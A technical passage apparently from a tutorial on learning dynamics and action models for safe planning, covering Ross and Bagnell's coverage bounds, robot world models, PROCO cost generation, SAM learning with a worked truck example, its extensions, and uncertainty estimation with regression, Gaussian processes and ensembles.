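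They begin with batch learning, where the engineer collects all the data from one exploration distribution ν, such as an expert's runs, then fits a model and plans once. J is the expected total cost of a policy, with costs multiplied by a further factor γ, slightly below 1, at each later step. For the learned policy π̂ and any other policy π′,

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + ½(c_π̂ + c_π′)·B·ε_model

ε_plan is the amount by which π′ beats π̂ in the model, which is at most zero if the planner finds the model's best policy. ε_model is the model's average error on the exploration data, where the error for a state-action pair is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted next-state probabilities. B is γ(C_max − C_min)/(1 − γ)², where C_max and C_min are the largest and smallest costs of a step. B grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), as in the Simulation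 Lemma.

The coverage factor c_π is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy π visits the pair to how often the pair occurs under ν. Suppose 0.1% of the recorded steps are on the ledge, spread evenly along it, while the learned policy spends all its time there, also spread evenly. Its coverage factor is 1,000. An average error of 0.001 on the recordings could then come entirely from an error of 1 on the ledge, where the predicted slip probability would be off by 50 percentage points. If no recorded step is on the ledge, the factor is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

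Every method depends on c_π′, because no method can compete with a policy that spends its time where there are no data. The engineer can keep this factor small by collecting data near a good policy. The factor for the learned policy π̂ is harder to control, since nobody knows π̂ before fitting the model, and the planner tends to choose policies that visit regions where a lack of data has made the cost look too low. The engineer could spread the exploration evenly over all states and actions, but the factor can then be as large as the number of state-action pairs, and the exploration would include driving into the ravine.

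Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to draw half of each round's new data from ν and half from the current policy, keep everything, refit the model and plan again. They adapted it from DAgger, an algorithm for imitation learning. It works because the loss due to model error is at most ½B times the sum of two average errors, one over the pairs that π̂ visits and one over the pairs that π′ visits. Batch learning measures neither directly and has to infer both from ν, which brings in the two coverage factors. The mixed data include the learned policy's own visits, so its error needs no such factor. The error for π′ is still at most c_π′ times the error under ν. Because c_π′ is never below 1, the whole sum is at most 2c_π′ times the error on the even mix, and the bound becomes

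J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + c_π′·B·ε_model

Here π̂ is the best policy from all the rounds, and both ε terms are averages over the rounds. The error in each round is the current model's error on data that the engineer collects after fitting it, so a low training error is not enough. Batch learning can achieve a low training error and still produce a bad policy. The fitting procedure must be "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the single best model in hindsight. For many common models, refitting to all the data with suitable regularisation achieves this. If any available model fits the combined data well, the method finds a good policy. If none does, the engineer learns that a richer class of models is needed.

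Ross and Bagnell tested this on Abbeel and Ng's helicopter simulator, which has 21 state dimensions and four controls. The tasks were to hover, with and without a one-step delay in the controls, and to circle with the nose pointing at the centre. Each method collected 100 transitions per round for hovering and 500 for circling, and they averaged the results over 20 repetitions. They tried three exploration distributions: states and actions scattered around the desired flight path, an expert controller, and the same controller with added noise. The mixed scheme beat batch learning with all three. In hovering, it did well with each distribution, while batch learning did well with only one in each version of the task. It also eventually hovered better than the expert controller, which was designed without accounting for the delay.

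Abbeel and Ng's algorithm improved at first and then reached a plateau, which Ross and Bagnell attributed to the lack of expert data after the first round. With 100 transitions per round, the expert's share would fall to 2% after 50 rounds, and fitting that 2% badly would add little to the training error of a model that can't fit everything. The 2005 theorem assumes that the model class contains the true dynamics, so the plateau doesn't contradict it. When controls are delayed, for instance, no model based only on the current state can be exactly right.

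The mixed scheme doesn't make data collection safe. During training, Ross and Bagnell stopped any hovering run that strayed too far, because the helicopter would then need to be recovered. Stopping a run is harmless in a simulator, but a real helicopter would need a pilot or a backup policy ready to take over.

### The same loop in 2025 and 2026

The two algorithms are now mainly of historical interest, but the practice they formalised is common in robot learning. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) present their clearest descendant, SAILOR, in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*. Following Ross and Bagnell, SAILOR trains its world model on a mixture of expert and learner data. A planner uses the model to correct a cloned policy's mistakes while the robot acts. On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, SAILOR beat the cloned policy trained on the same demonstrations. Cloning still fell short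 in tests with 5 to 10 times as many demonstrations. Mixing in expert data improved early results on one task and final results on another. Using about 20% of the robot's interaction budget to run the cloned policy before the main loop also helped.

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the loop on a real robot arm with tasks such as scooping peanuts and wiping a whiteboard. The policy was a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In each of two rounds, the robot made 50 runs per kind of task. The researchers refitted a video world model to these runs and a large older dataset, generated 500 imagined runs per task, and trained the policy on the successful runs, both real and imagined. The success rate rose 39.2 percentage points above the starting policy's, and 11.6 of these points came from the imagined runs.

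They also checked the world model on 50 recorded clips of physical contact, 30 of which ended in success and 20 in failure. A model tuned only on expert runs wrongly predicted success for 11 of the 20 failures. A model tuned on the robot's own runs as well did so for only 1, but it wrongly predicted failure for 4 of the 30 successes, up from 2. The second model also had more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including failures. Still, a planner can exploit a model that predicts success for more than half of the failures.

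Current versions of the loop often train the model on failed runs but don't train the policy to copy them. A failed grasp is still accurate evidence of what that movement does, even though it is a bad example for the policy. *Learning from Failure* (2026) refits its dynamics model to every run, but trains the policy on successful runs and on corrected versions of failed ones. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), which adapts the method of Guo and colleagues, also updates the world model with successes and failures, and leaves the failures out of the policy's training data.

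*Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) found that, on a task of pushing a block to a target, adding 8,000 failed runs lowered the success rate of a cloned policy from 15.1% to 13.6%. The same runs raised the average success rate of policies trained in a world model from 17.3% to 18.5%, although this gain is smaller than the variation between training runs.

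### What expert data leave out

An expert's recordings show what happened after the actions the expert chose. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the data determine P(s′ | s, a) for that action but not for any other. A model can then fit the recordings perfectly while ignoring the action, because the state alone is enough to predict what comes next. For example, if the cart's driver always slows down on ice and never slides, a model could learn that the cart crosses ice safely at any speed.

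*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) found that video models of robot arms, when trained on expert data, showed the robot getting closer to success regardless of the commanded movement. The remedy was to collect episodes that reveal the influence of the actions. Adding 500 of these to 3,000 demonstrations produced a model that followed commands for the arm's movement as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes. *OpenWAM* (2026) addresses the same gap in simulation by returning to a state from the task and trying several actions from it.

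Failures are scarce too, because people usually record demonstrations to show how a task should go. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) found that when a robot failed to make proper contact with an object, pretrained world models predicted the outcome barely better than a baseline that assumes nothing moves. Training on simulated failures improved predictions on real video, including a test set of 300 real failures. In driving, *ReSim* (2025) argues that earlier models could not reproduce collisions because their data lacked non-expert actions, and adds simulated drives with randomly chosen steering and speed.

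Recoveries are missing for the same reason, since an expert who makes no mistakes never has to correct one. *SAFER* (2026) describes a way to stage them in a driving simulator. For a few steps, the simulator replaces the expert's decision with its opposite, so the car brakes when it should drive on or drives on when it should brake. The expert then takes over again. The dataset also contains drives by half-trained policies, with each state labeled with the action the expert would have taken. The world model learns from the transitions where each mistake leads, while the policy learns how to respond from the expert's labels.

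Different ways of collecting failures produce different kinds of mistakes. *WorldGuide* (2026) uses random disturbances to produce a broad range of crude errors, such as knocking an object over, and half-trained policies to produce failures that come close to success. *PlayWorld* (2026) gathers varied data on a large scale by letting real robots play unsupervised. Unsupervised play is reasonable for an arm handling soft objects at a table, but not for a helicopter. Where a real failure could hurt someone, the failure data has to come from a simulator, a staged low-speed test or the learned model itself.

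### Generating cost data when violations are rare

Using a model to generate examples of failure seems circular when its training data contain none. PROCO, a method that Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, therefore adds knowledge of the constraint from outside the data. It targets states that still satisfy the constraint but from which a violation is unavoidable. For example, if a supervisor stops a robot just before it hits an obstacle, the last recorded state breaks no constraint, so a learner may treat it as a good state to reach.

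PROCO first fits an ensemble of dynamics models to the recordings. A large language model then receives a description of the state variables and the safety constraint, and writes a cost function that marks unsafe states. It is instructed to make the function stricter than the constraint, so that states near a violation also count as unsafe. The engineer tests the function on up to 100 known violations and on the safe recordings. It must flag every violation and may flag only a limited share of the safe recordings. If the function fails either test, the language model tries again with feedback.

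Next, the method uses the current policy to generate short imagined runs from recorded states, adding noise to the actions, and keeps the runs that end up unsafe. From these it learns a value that indicates whether a violation can still be avoided, using the worst prediction in the ensemble. The stricter cost function puts the imagined violation closer to the recorded state, so the model doesn't have to predict as far ahead. The method uses the imagined runs only to estimate safety and still estimates reward from the recordings.

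Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods for learning safe policies from recordings and tested them on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They removed every violation from the training data and set aside 100 per task to check the cost function. In the table, they call a policy safe if its cost is below 1, and a reward of 1 matches the best run in the dataset.

| Method | Average cost, alone → with PROCO | Safe tasks out of 17 | Average reward |
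|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 | 0.38 → 0.19 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.14 |

The reductions in cost are large, but the policies lost between half and almost three quarters of their reward. A policy can also count as "safe" here without meeting the stated aim of zero violations. The threshold of 1 stands for 10 units of cost per episode, so even the best average, 0.60, means about 6 units.

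When Xue and colleagues removed the dynamics model and only relabelled the recordings with the cost function, safety became much worse, which suggests that the imagined violations contributed. Longer imagined runs made little difference in tasks with easily learned dynamics, but reduced safety in the navigation tasks, where the dynamics were harder to learn. DeepSeek R1 gave less safe policies than o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The method also depends on state variables that a written rule can refer to, such as the distance to an obstacle, and Xue and colleagues leave camera images to future work. PROCO is therefore most useful when people can describe the danger but recording it is impractical. When the full set of recorded violations was available, adding PROCO to FISOR improved safety but reduced reward.

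### What to record

- Record the state, the commanded action and the next state, with timestamps. If commands take effect late, record the recent commands as part of the state.
- Note who or what chose each action: the expert, a numbered version of the policy, added noise or a person who took over. Without this, nobody can keep an even mix of expert and policy data or work out which policies the data cover.
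- Keep failed runs and near misses. Mark each safety event at the step where it happened, separately from whether the task succeeded.
- Write down why each run ended. If someone stopped it to prevent an accident, mark the last state so that the learner doesn't take it for a safe one.
- Where the agent has made a mistake, record the recovery, and ask the expert what the right action would have been.
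- Log actions that had no effect, with an explicit failure signal if possible. Walsh and colleagues' method for learning the preconditions of unreliable actions depends on one.
- Save the model's predicted reward and risk before each run, so that runs that turn out worse than predicted are easy to find.
- Record the starting conditions and anything that varies between runs, such as load, weather and battery charge. *World-Gymnast* (2026) proposes updating its world model with real runs from starting scenes unlike those in its training data, and an engineer can find such runs only if the log describes how they began.

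## Learning rules for actions from demonstrations

If a list of true-or-false facts, such as "the truck is at the depot", can describe the state, an engineer can use the recordings to fit a model that never allows an action that would fail, although it may forbid some that would work. This guarantee needs no minimum amount of data, but a model learned from very few recordings allows very little.

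The learned rules form an action model, which lists each action's preconditions (what must be true before it) and effects (what it changes). Planning researchers write these rules in STRIPS, a notation from 1971, or in PDDL, the field's standard language. The rules are "lifted", meaning they have parameters, so one rule for Load(package, truck, location) covers every package, truck and location. Filling in particular objects gives a "grounded" action, such as loading package 7 onto truck 2 at the depot.

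### What makes an action model safe

Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, call a learned model safe if it meets this condition for every state s and every grounded action a:

pre(a) ⊆ s ⟹ pre\*(a) ⊆ s and a(s) = a\*(s)

Here pre(a) is the set of preconditions in the learned model and a(s) is the next state it predicts. The asterisks mark the true preconditions and next state. In words, whenever the model allows an action, the action really is possible and has exactly the predicted result.

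A model can fit every recording and still be unsafe. For example, if a model has correct effects but no preconditions, no recording of successful actions contradicts it, yet a planner using it may produce a plan that loads a truck with a package that is in another city. Juba and colleagues point out that well-known learning algorithms such as ARMS, LOCM and FAMA look for a model that explains the recordings but don't guarantee that the model is safe.

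An action model is called "safe" here only because it correctly predicts every state of any plan it allows. Such a model can correctly predict that a robot arm will crush a fragile block, and the planner will still choose that action unless a constraint forbids it. In PDDL3, an extension of PDDL, the engineer can write safety constraints separately, as conditions on the whole plan. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) gives the example of a rule against ever placing a block on top of a fragile one. If the state includes the facts that a constraint mentions, a plan that satisfies the constraint in the safe model also satisfies it in the environment. Hard constraints need this kind of certainty. In the terms of the Simulation Lemma, ε and η are both zero for any plan the model allows.

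### SAM learning on a truck and a package

Juba and colleagues' algorithm is called Safe Action Model (SAM) learning. Its input is a set of recordings in which every action succeeded.

1. For each action in the recordings, list every fact that its parameters can fill, together with the negation of each fact. Make all of these preconditions, and give the action no effects.
2. Take a recorded step, which consists of the state before, the action and the state after. Delete from the action's preconditions everything that was false in the state before.
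3. Add to the action's effects everything that is true in the state after but was false in the state before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every recorded step, then give the finished model to an ordinary planner.

Each action's preconditions initially include every fact and its negation, so the action cannot be taken in any state. Its first recorded use removes the false one from each pair, which halves the list of preconditions. The model excludes actions that were never recorded.

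Juba and colleagues' example has one truck, one package and three locations, A, B and C. In the first trajectory, the truck and the package start at A, and the truck drives to B and then C. The second starts the same way, but the truck loads the package at A and drives to B. In the third, the truck starts at A and the package at B. The truck drives to B, loads the package, drives to C and unloads it.

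The rule for Move has three parameters, which are a truck, its old location and its new location. Only one kind of fact applies to these parameters, "truck at location", and the location can be either the old or the new one. With the negations, that makes four candidate preconditions. When the truck first drives from A to B, it starts at A and not at B, so SAM deletes "truck not at the old location" and "truck at the new location". Afterwards the truck is at B and no longer at A, and SAM adds both changes to the rule as effects. The drive from B to C fits the same rule, so SAM leaves the rule unchanged. SAM learns the other two actions in the same way.

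| Action | Candidates at the start | Preconditions left | Effects learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 4 | truck at old location; truck not at new location | truck at new location; truck not at old location |
| Load | 6 | truck at location; package at location; package not on truck | package on truck; package not at location |
| Unload | 6 | truck at location; package on truck; package not at location | package at location; package not on truck |

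Each learned rule has one more precondition than the true rule. For example, Move requires that the truck is not already at its destination. This does no harm, because a truck at one location is never at another. The third trajectory alone would have been enough, because it contains all three actions.

### Why an allowed action cannot fail

The proof starts with the preconditions. The learned list always includes all the true ones, because it initially contains every fact and SAM deletes a fact only if it was false when the action succeeded. Such a fact can't be a true precondition. So whenever the learned preconditions hold, the true ones hold too, and the action is possible.

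The predicted result also has to be right. SAM never lists a false effect, because it adds an effect only when a recorded action has brought about the change. But it can miss a true effect. Suppose driving a truck also switches on its headlights, but the headlights were already on before every recorded drive. SAM learns no effect on the headlights, but it keeps "headlights on" as a precondition. The model therefore allows a drive only when the headlights are already on, so the missing effect makes no difference. The same reasoning covers every missed effect. A true effect holds after each use of the action, so if no recorded use brought it about, it must have held before each of those uses as well.

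### Solvable problems without a plan

This caution leaves some solvable problems without a plan. Suppose someone washed every truck in the recordings before it was loaded. "Truck is clean" then stays among the preconditions of Load. If a new problem starts with a muddy truck and the recordings don't include the washing itself, the planner finds no plan, even though a muddy truck can carry packages.

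Juba and colleagues prove that no safe model consistent with the recordings allows an action in a state where SAM's model forbids it. Every precondition that SAM keeps was true each time the action was recorded, so it may be a real precondition. If it is, a model without it would be unsafe.

A problem for which the planner finds no plan may therefore still be solvable. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) uses Bayes' rule to calculate how often this happens. If 90% of problems are solvable and planning with the learned model fails on 5% of those, about 31% of the problems that get no plan do have a solution. A sensible response is to ask for a demonstration of how to solve the problem, much as Walsh and colleagues' agents ask their teacher.

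With SAM learning, poor coverage can keep the planner from finding some plans, but the plans it does find are still safe. This holds for any new problem with the same true rules, however much it differs from the demonstrations. Under the bounds of Ross and Bagnell, by contrast, a lack of data in some region could make the learned policy bad without warning.

### How many demonstrations are enough

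Juba and colleagues prove a bound on the number of demonstrations, m, that make the model useful. Suppose the demonstrations solve problems drawn at random from some source, and new problems come from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model then fails to solve at most a fraction ε of the new solvable problems if

m ≥ (1/ε)(2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ)), where N = Σ over F, A of Π over t of arity(A, t)^arity(F, t)

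F ranges over the kinds of fact, A over the actions and t over the types of object. Action A has arity(A, t) parameters of type t, and fact F has arity(F, t). N is therefore the number of ways to fill the facts with the actions' parameters.

In the proof of the bound, a model is bad if more than a fraction ε of new demonstrations would contain a step that it forbids. SAM can return a particular bad model only if none of the m recorded demonstrations contradicts it. The probability of this is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). For each of the N ways to fill a fact, the preconditions can contain the fact, its negation or neither, and so can the effects, so there are at most 3^(2N) models. The probability that SAM returns any bad model is therefore at most 3^(2N)·e^(−εm), and requiring this to be at most δ gives the bound.

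In the truck example, Juba and colleagues count two kinds of fact, "truck at location" and "package on truck". Move's parameters can fill the first in two ways but cannot fill the second, because they don't include a package. The parameters of Load and Unload can each fill the first fact in one way and the second in one way, so N is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. For ε = δ = 5%, the bound is 20 × (12 × 1.0986 + 2.9957) = 323.6, so 324 demonstrations are enough. The rules also use a third fact, "package at location", which Load and Unload can each fill in one way. Counting it raises N to 8 and the bound to 412.

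The experiments needed far fewer. Juba and colleagues took twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, parking cars and pointing satellites, and generated demonstrations with a planner that used the true rules. SAM recovered the true rules from one trajectory in eleven of the domains and from two in Parking. FAMA also recovered them each time, but needed up to four trajectories and often many more steps. On the largest version of Floortile, in which robots paint a floor, SAM used 16 steps and FAMA 52.

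Much of the gap between two and 324 arises because the bound must hold for every possible source of problems, including one where a crucial situation arises in just over 5% of them. Seeing such a situation at least once with 95% probability takes 59 demonstrations. The proof also adds up the risk from all 3¹², or 531,441, possible models as if each were eliminated separately, although the same few steps eliminate most of them. Finally, it counts a whole trajectory as one piece of evidence, but the Parking trajectories contained up to 72 steps, each testing all of an action's preconditions at once.

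The experiments also stopped as soon as the learned rules matched the true ones, which someone who doesn't know the true rules can't check. One demonstration may well have produced the right model, but claiming that it will work on new problems requires either the bound or a separate test.

### The 2017 version and the number of objects

Stern and Juba wanted plans for cases where an agent cannot recover from a failed step, such as a team of tiny robots delivering a drug inside a patient's body. Their algorithm is cautious in the same way as SAM but learns each grounded action separately, so it treats driving from A to B and driving from B to C as unrelated actions. In their version of the truck example, the package was at B during the only recorded drive from A to B, so the learned rule allowed that drive only when the package was at B. The algorithm needed another recording to remove this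 condition. In the lifted version, Move has no package parameter, so its learned rule cannot include a condition on the package's location.

Their bound on the number of demonstrations is

m ≥ (2 ln d)(|A|/ε)(|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

where |A| is the number of grounded actions, |X| is the number of state variables, and d is the largest number of values that a variable can take. With one truck, one package and three locations, there are six possible drives, three loadings and three unloadings. The truck's position has three values and the package's has four, so for ε = δ = 5% the bound is about 7,300 demonstrations. With 20 locations there are 420 grounded actions, and the bound rises to about 820,000. The 2021 bound stays the same however many locations there are. The lifted rules also carry over to new objects, so a model learned with eight blocks can plan for nine.

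### Shared objects, quantities and noise

The proof for SAM assumes that actions are deterministic and that nothing else changes the state. It also assumes that the recordings show every fact correctly and name every object that the action involves. Preconditions and effects must be plain lists of facts, and each parameter of an action must stand for a different object. Juba and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for video games or for warehouses with reliable sensors.

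Their Extended SAM relaxes the assumption that an action's arguments are all different objects. Suppose a recording shows Connect(x, y) with the same machine as both x and y, and the machine then lights up. The learner can't tell whether the action lights x, y or both. Extended SAM therefore allows the action only where this doesn't matter, such as when x and y are again the same machine or when both are already lit. This keeps the safety guarantee, but the number of extra rules can grow exponentially.

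Quantities such as fuel don't fit into lists of true-or-false facts, but the same caution can still work in simple cases. If a truck can make a trip at any fuel level within some unbroken range, it can make the trip at any level between the lowest and highest at which it was recorded doing so. The fuel used must also be exactly predictable, such as a fixed amount per trip. None of the 2025 and 2026 methods below handles quantities, and engineers usually fit a numerical model instead for systems described mostly by quantities.

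Noise is more dangerous for SAM. Suppose a faulty sensor reports once that the truck was somewhere else when it loaded a package. SAM deletes "truck at location" from the preconditions of Load and never restores it, so a plan may have a truck load a package that is in another town. Juba and colleagues believe the algorithm can be extended to random noise if the noise rate is the same for every fact or known for each one. The model would then be safe only with high probability. If the environment is also random and the noise rates are unknown and differ between facts, they argue that learning a safe model appears to be impossible. The learner couldn't distinguish a true precondition that the sensors sometimes misreport from a fact that merely tends to be true at the same time. When the effects are random, the rules need probabilities, and learning those has its own bounds on the amount of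 data needed.

### Missing facts and incomplete recordings

The part of the proof about effects fails when observations are missing. Suppose a camera shows that a truck's headlights were off before a drive but doesn't show them afterwards. SAM deletes "headlights on" from the preconditions but doesn't learn that driving switches them on, so the model predicts the wrong state. One way to fix this is to delete a precondition only if the recording shows the fact both before and after the action. The proof then holds, but the model is more restrictive because fewer steps count as evidence. Juba and colleagues expected guarantees to be possible when the missing information is sufficiently benign. Le, Juba and Stern published work on safe models under partial observability in 2024.

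Other researchers have studied how little a recording can contain while still allowing the true rules to be recovered. In *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States*, Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner (2025) note that recordings rarely name every object an action affects. In a sliding-tile puzzle, a log might contain only "up", but a STRIPS rule has to mention the tile, the cell it leaves and the cell it enters. Their algorithm, SYNTH, searches for descriptions that pick out exactly one object in every recorded state, such as "the blank cell", then "the cell next to it", then "the tile in that cell". It uses these descriptions to fill in the missing objects, then learns the rules in much the usual way.

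SYNTH learned the correct rules in every benchmark domain that Jansen and colleagues tried, from recordings with about half of the usual action parameters. However, they had to choose long enough recordings and large enough problems. When the puzzle described cells by separate row and column coordinates, SYNTH needed a five-by-five board, because on smaller boards it found descriptions that were valid only by coincidence. In a domain with two rooms, it learned to refer to "the other room", which would be ambiguous in a building with three rooms, but the learned rules didn't use this description.

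Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions and States*, go further and leave out the states. Their SIFT+ algorithm proposes hidden facts and checks them against the order of the actions. In a block-stacking domain, it might propose a fact that picking up a block makes true and putting one down makes false. If the recordings never contain two pick-ups without a put-down between them, SIFT+ keeps the fact, which means "the hand is holding this block". A related algorithm, SYNTH+, also uses a few observed facts.

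In all 14 tests of SIFT+ and all three of SYNTH+, the learned rules correctly classified every test sequence as possible or impossible. The SIFT+ recordings contained only 55% of the original action parameters on average. The search can be slow. In Driverlog, a domain with drivers, trucks and packages, SIFT+ tested about 1.5 million candidate facts of one type and took 31 hours.

Both papers prove that sufficiently rich recordings yield rules equivalent to the true ones. This guarantee is weaker than SAM's for anyone with a fixed set of recordings, because it doesn't ensure that a model learned from less data is safe. A user who doesn't know the true rules also has no direct way to check that the recordings were rich enough.

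### Neural networks and images

Neural networks can also fill in missing information. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (Reiter, Gebler and Geffner, 2026) presents DIAS, which trains a network on complete states and the names of the actions, but not the objects each action involved. DIAS estimates those objects, predicts the next state with its current rules, and adjusts the rules by gradient descent to improve the prediction. After training, it converts the network's parameters into ordinary rules for a planner.

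Reiter and colleagues trained DIAS ten times on each of 14 domains and compared its predictions with the true rules on larger problems. They call a model sound if every next state it predicts is really reachable, and complete if it predicts every state that is. An unsound model can produce plans that fail, and an incomplete one may miss plans that would work. Given only the action names, DIAS learned a model that was both sound and complete in every run on nine domains, and in 110 of the 140 runs overall. The model was sound in 119 runs. When the recordings also named the objects, it was sound in all 140.

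Some failures were safe. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, all ten runs from action names alone produced sound models, but only two of those models were complete. The training data came from random moves, which soon pushed boxes into corners and left much of the puzzle unexplored. Results were worse in the two satellite domains, where no run from action names alone produced a sound model.

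DIAS owes much of its soundness to the same idea as SAM, which is to keep as many preconditions as the recordings allow. A term in its loss function rewards the network for this. In an experiment with 70 runs, the full method learned 56 models exactly. Without that term, 64 models were still complete, but only 12 were sound. Unlike SAM's proof, the term doesn't guarantee a sound model. When Reiter and colleagues flipped an average of one fact per recorded step, only 40 of 70 runs gave a sound model.

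*Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) presents NeSyAM, a method that learns from camera images, some of which may be missing or show only part of the scene. It also receives the actions and a full list of facts for the final state. If the gripper is out of view after a robot picks up a block, the image doesn't show whether the robot is holding it, but later images or the final state may. For each pair of an action and a fact, NeSyAM assigns a probability to each of four roles: the fact is irrelevant to the action, the action requires it and leaves it true, the action makes it true, or the action requires it and makes it false. It combines these probabilities with the images to infer the hidden states across the whole recording.

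Kikaj and colleagues compared NeSyAM with an earlier method, ROSAME-I, in six visual domains. With a full view, NeSyAM recovered all the relevant roles, but ROSAME-I did better across all candidate pairs. With part of the view blocked, NeSyAM recovered the relevant roles more consistently, while results across all pairs were mixed. NeSyAM does not guarantee safety, because misreading an image can have the same effect as a faulty sensor, and a rule that is probably right may still allow an action that fails.

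### Learning by chosen experiments

Many effects depend on the situation. Wiping a plate cleans it if the sponge is clean, but makes it dirtier if the sponge is dirty. The wipe can also knock over a can standing on the plate, although the can is not one of the action's parameters. Juba and colleagues suggest extending SAM by tracking every possible condition up to a fixed number of facts. Mordoch, Scala, Stern and Juba developed this into Conditional-SAM in 2024. Like SAM, it is cautious, but it has far more possibilities to rule out, so it needs more data.

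*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents OHCAM, an algorithm that lets the agent choose its own experiments. OHCAM starts with three simple hypotheses about each fact that an action might change: the action never affects it, always makes it true, or always makes it false. It adds conditions one at a time, only where a more complicated hypothesis could score higher than the current best. Each extra condition and each wrong prediction lowers a hypothesis's score, but no single error eliminates it, so one faulty observation does much less damage than it does to SAM.

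To choose an action, OHCAM simulates sequences of several actions and looks for those where the likely hypotheses predict different outcomes. If one hypothesis predicts that a wipe will clean the plate and another that it will leave a smear, trying the wipe is informative. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, updates the scores and plans again. It also learns from actions that fail, because a failure is evidence about the preconditions.

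Jewett and colleagues gave each method 100 actions in each of six domains, then tested the learned rules on ten harder problems. Conditional-SAM received recordings from a planner that knew the true rules, with 20% random actions mixed in. A problem counted as solved only if the plan reached the goal without a failed action.

| Domain | OHCAM, own experiments | Conditional-SAM, expert recordings |
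|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 96% | 100% |
| Maintenance | 100% | 98% |
| Briefcase | 100% | 60% |
| Miconic | 100% | 82% |
| CityCar | 70% | 10% |
| Nurikabe | 96% | 0% |

According to Jewett and colleagues, Conditional-SAM did badly in the larger domains because its strict standard of safety needs more data than 100 actions provide. Its rules remained too restrictive, a drawback it shares with ordinary SAM learning. The table treats finding no plan the same as finding a plan that fails, although the difference matters a great deal for a machine that can do damage.

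OHCAM was also tested on a real robot arm with about 5% noise in perception and movement. After 250 actions in each of two tasks, stacking magnetic blocks and cleaning plates, it solved all the test problems. A model without conditional effects solved 20% and 40% of them, and Conditional-SAM failed because it couldn't handle the noise.

OHCAM lacks the safety guarantee both while it learns and afterwards. The most informative actions for it to try are often ones that a safe model would forbid, because its hypotheses differ on whether they are possible. A failed wipe does little harm, but a physical system that can break needs limits on what it may try. The two approaches can still be combined, because SAM's guarantee holds no matter who chose the recorded steps, provided the steps succeeded and were recorded accurately. An engineer could let an agent experiment where failures are harmless,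 then fit a safe model to the successful steps and use it where failures do harm, as long as the same rules hold in both places. Jewett and colleagues found that the other learning methods, including Conditional-SAM, solved more problems when they learned from OHCAM's experiments than from random actions.

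## Fitting a numerical model and measuring its uncertainty

When true-or-false facts cannot describe the state, engineers fit a numerical model. No such model is exact, so the planner also needs an estimate of how far off each prediction may be. These estimates tend to be good near the training data, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that they can fail when the environment changes or when the model predicts many steps ahead.

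The choice of model depends first on whether the state is observed as a short list of measurements or as images. For measurements, the main options are linear regression, Gaussian processes and ensembles of neural networks, listed roughly from least to most data needed. Images usually require a world model. But if the camera is only used to locate the cart, it may be easier to compute the cart's position with a separate detector and fit one of the simpler models to it.

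### Linear regression and Gaussian processes

Linear regression predicts the next state as ŝ′ = Wφ(s, a). Here φ(s, a) is a list of features, such as speed, speed squared and throttle, and W is a matrix of coefficients. Training minimises

Σᵢ ‖s′ᵢ − Wφ(sᵢ, aᵢ)‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term, the regularisation, keeps coefficients small when the data contain little information about them. The method suits small datasets and systems whose physics suggests the right features. If the features can represent the true dynamics and the noise has variance σ², lack of data adds a variance of σ²φᵀA⁻¹φ to each prediction, where A = Σᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ + λI. With throttle as the only feature, this is σ²φ²/(Σᵢφᵢ² + λ). Doubling the data roughly halves this variance, and doubling the throttle for which we predict quadruples it. But if the features are wrong, the formula can give a tiny variance for a prediction that is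 far from the truth.

A Gaussian process needs no list of features. The engineer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which states how similar the outcomes at two state-action pairs should be. Let y be the recorded outcomes, K the kernel values between all recorded pairs, and k(x) the kernel values between a new pair x and the recorded ones. The prediction at x then has

mean = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x)

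The mean is a weighted sum of recorded outcomes. The variance is small near the recordings and returns to its starting value, k(x, x), far from them. For example, take a single recording, a noise variance of 1% of the starting value, and the common bell-shaped kernel. The variance is about 1% of the starting value at the recording, 64% at one length scale away and almost 100% at three. The length scale is the distance over which the kernel expects outcomes to stay similar. Training chooses it, along with σ², by minimising

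½yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y + ½ log det(K + σ²I)

Gaussian processes suit smooth systems with few dimensions. They are practical for up to a few thousand recorded transitions, because exact computation time grows with the cube of the number of transitions. The accuracy of the error bars depends on the kernel. If the kernel assumes that grip changes gradually, for example, the error bar will be too small just past the edge of a patch of ice.

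### Ensembles of neural networks

Neural networks can fit systems with many dimensions and abrupt changes, but they usually need more data. In a probabilistic ensemble, several networks learn the same transitions, and each predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for every component of the next state. Leaving out constants, the loss for one component is

Σᵢ [ (s′ᵢ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ² + log σᵢ² ]

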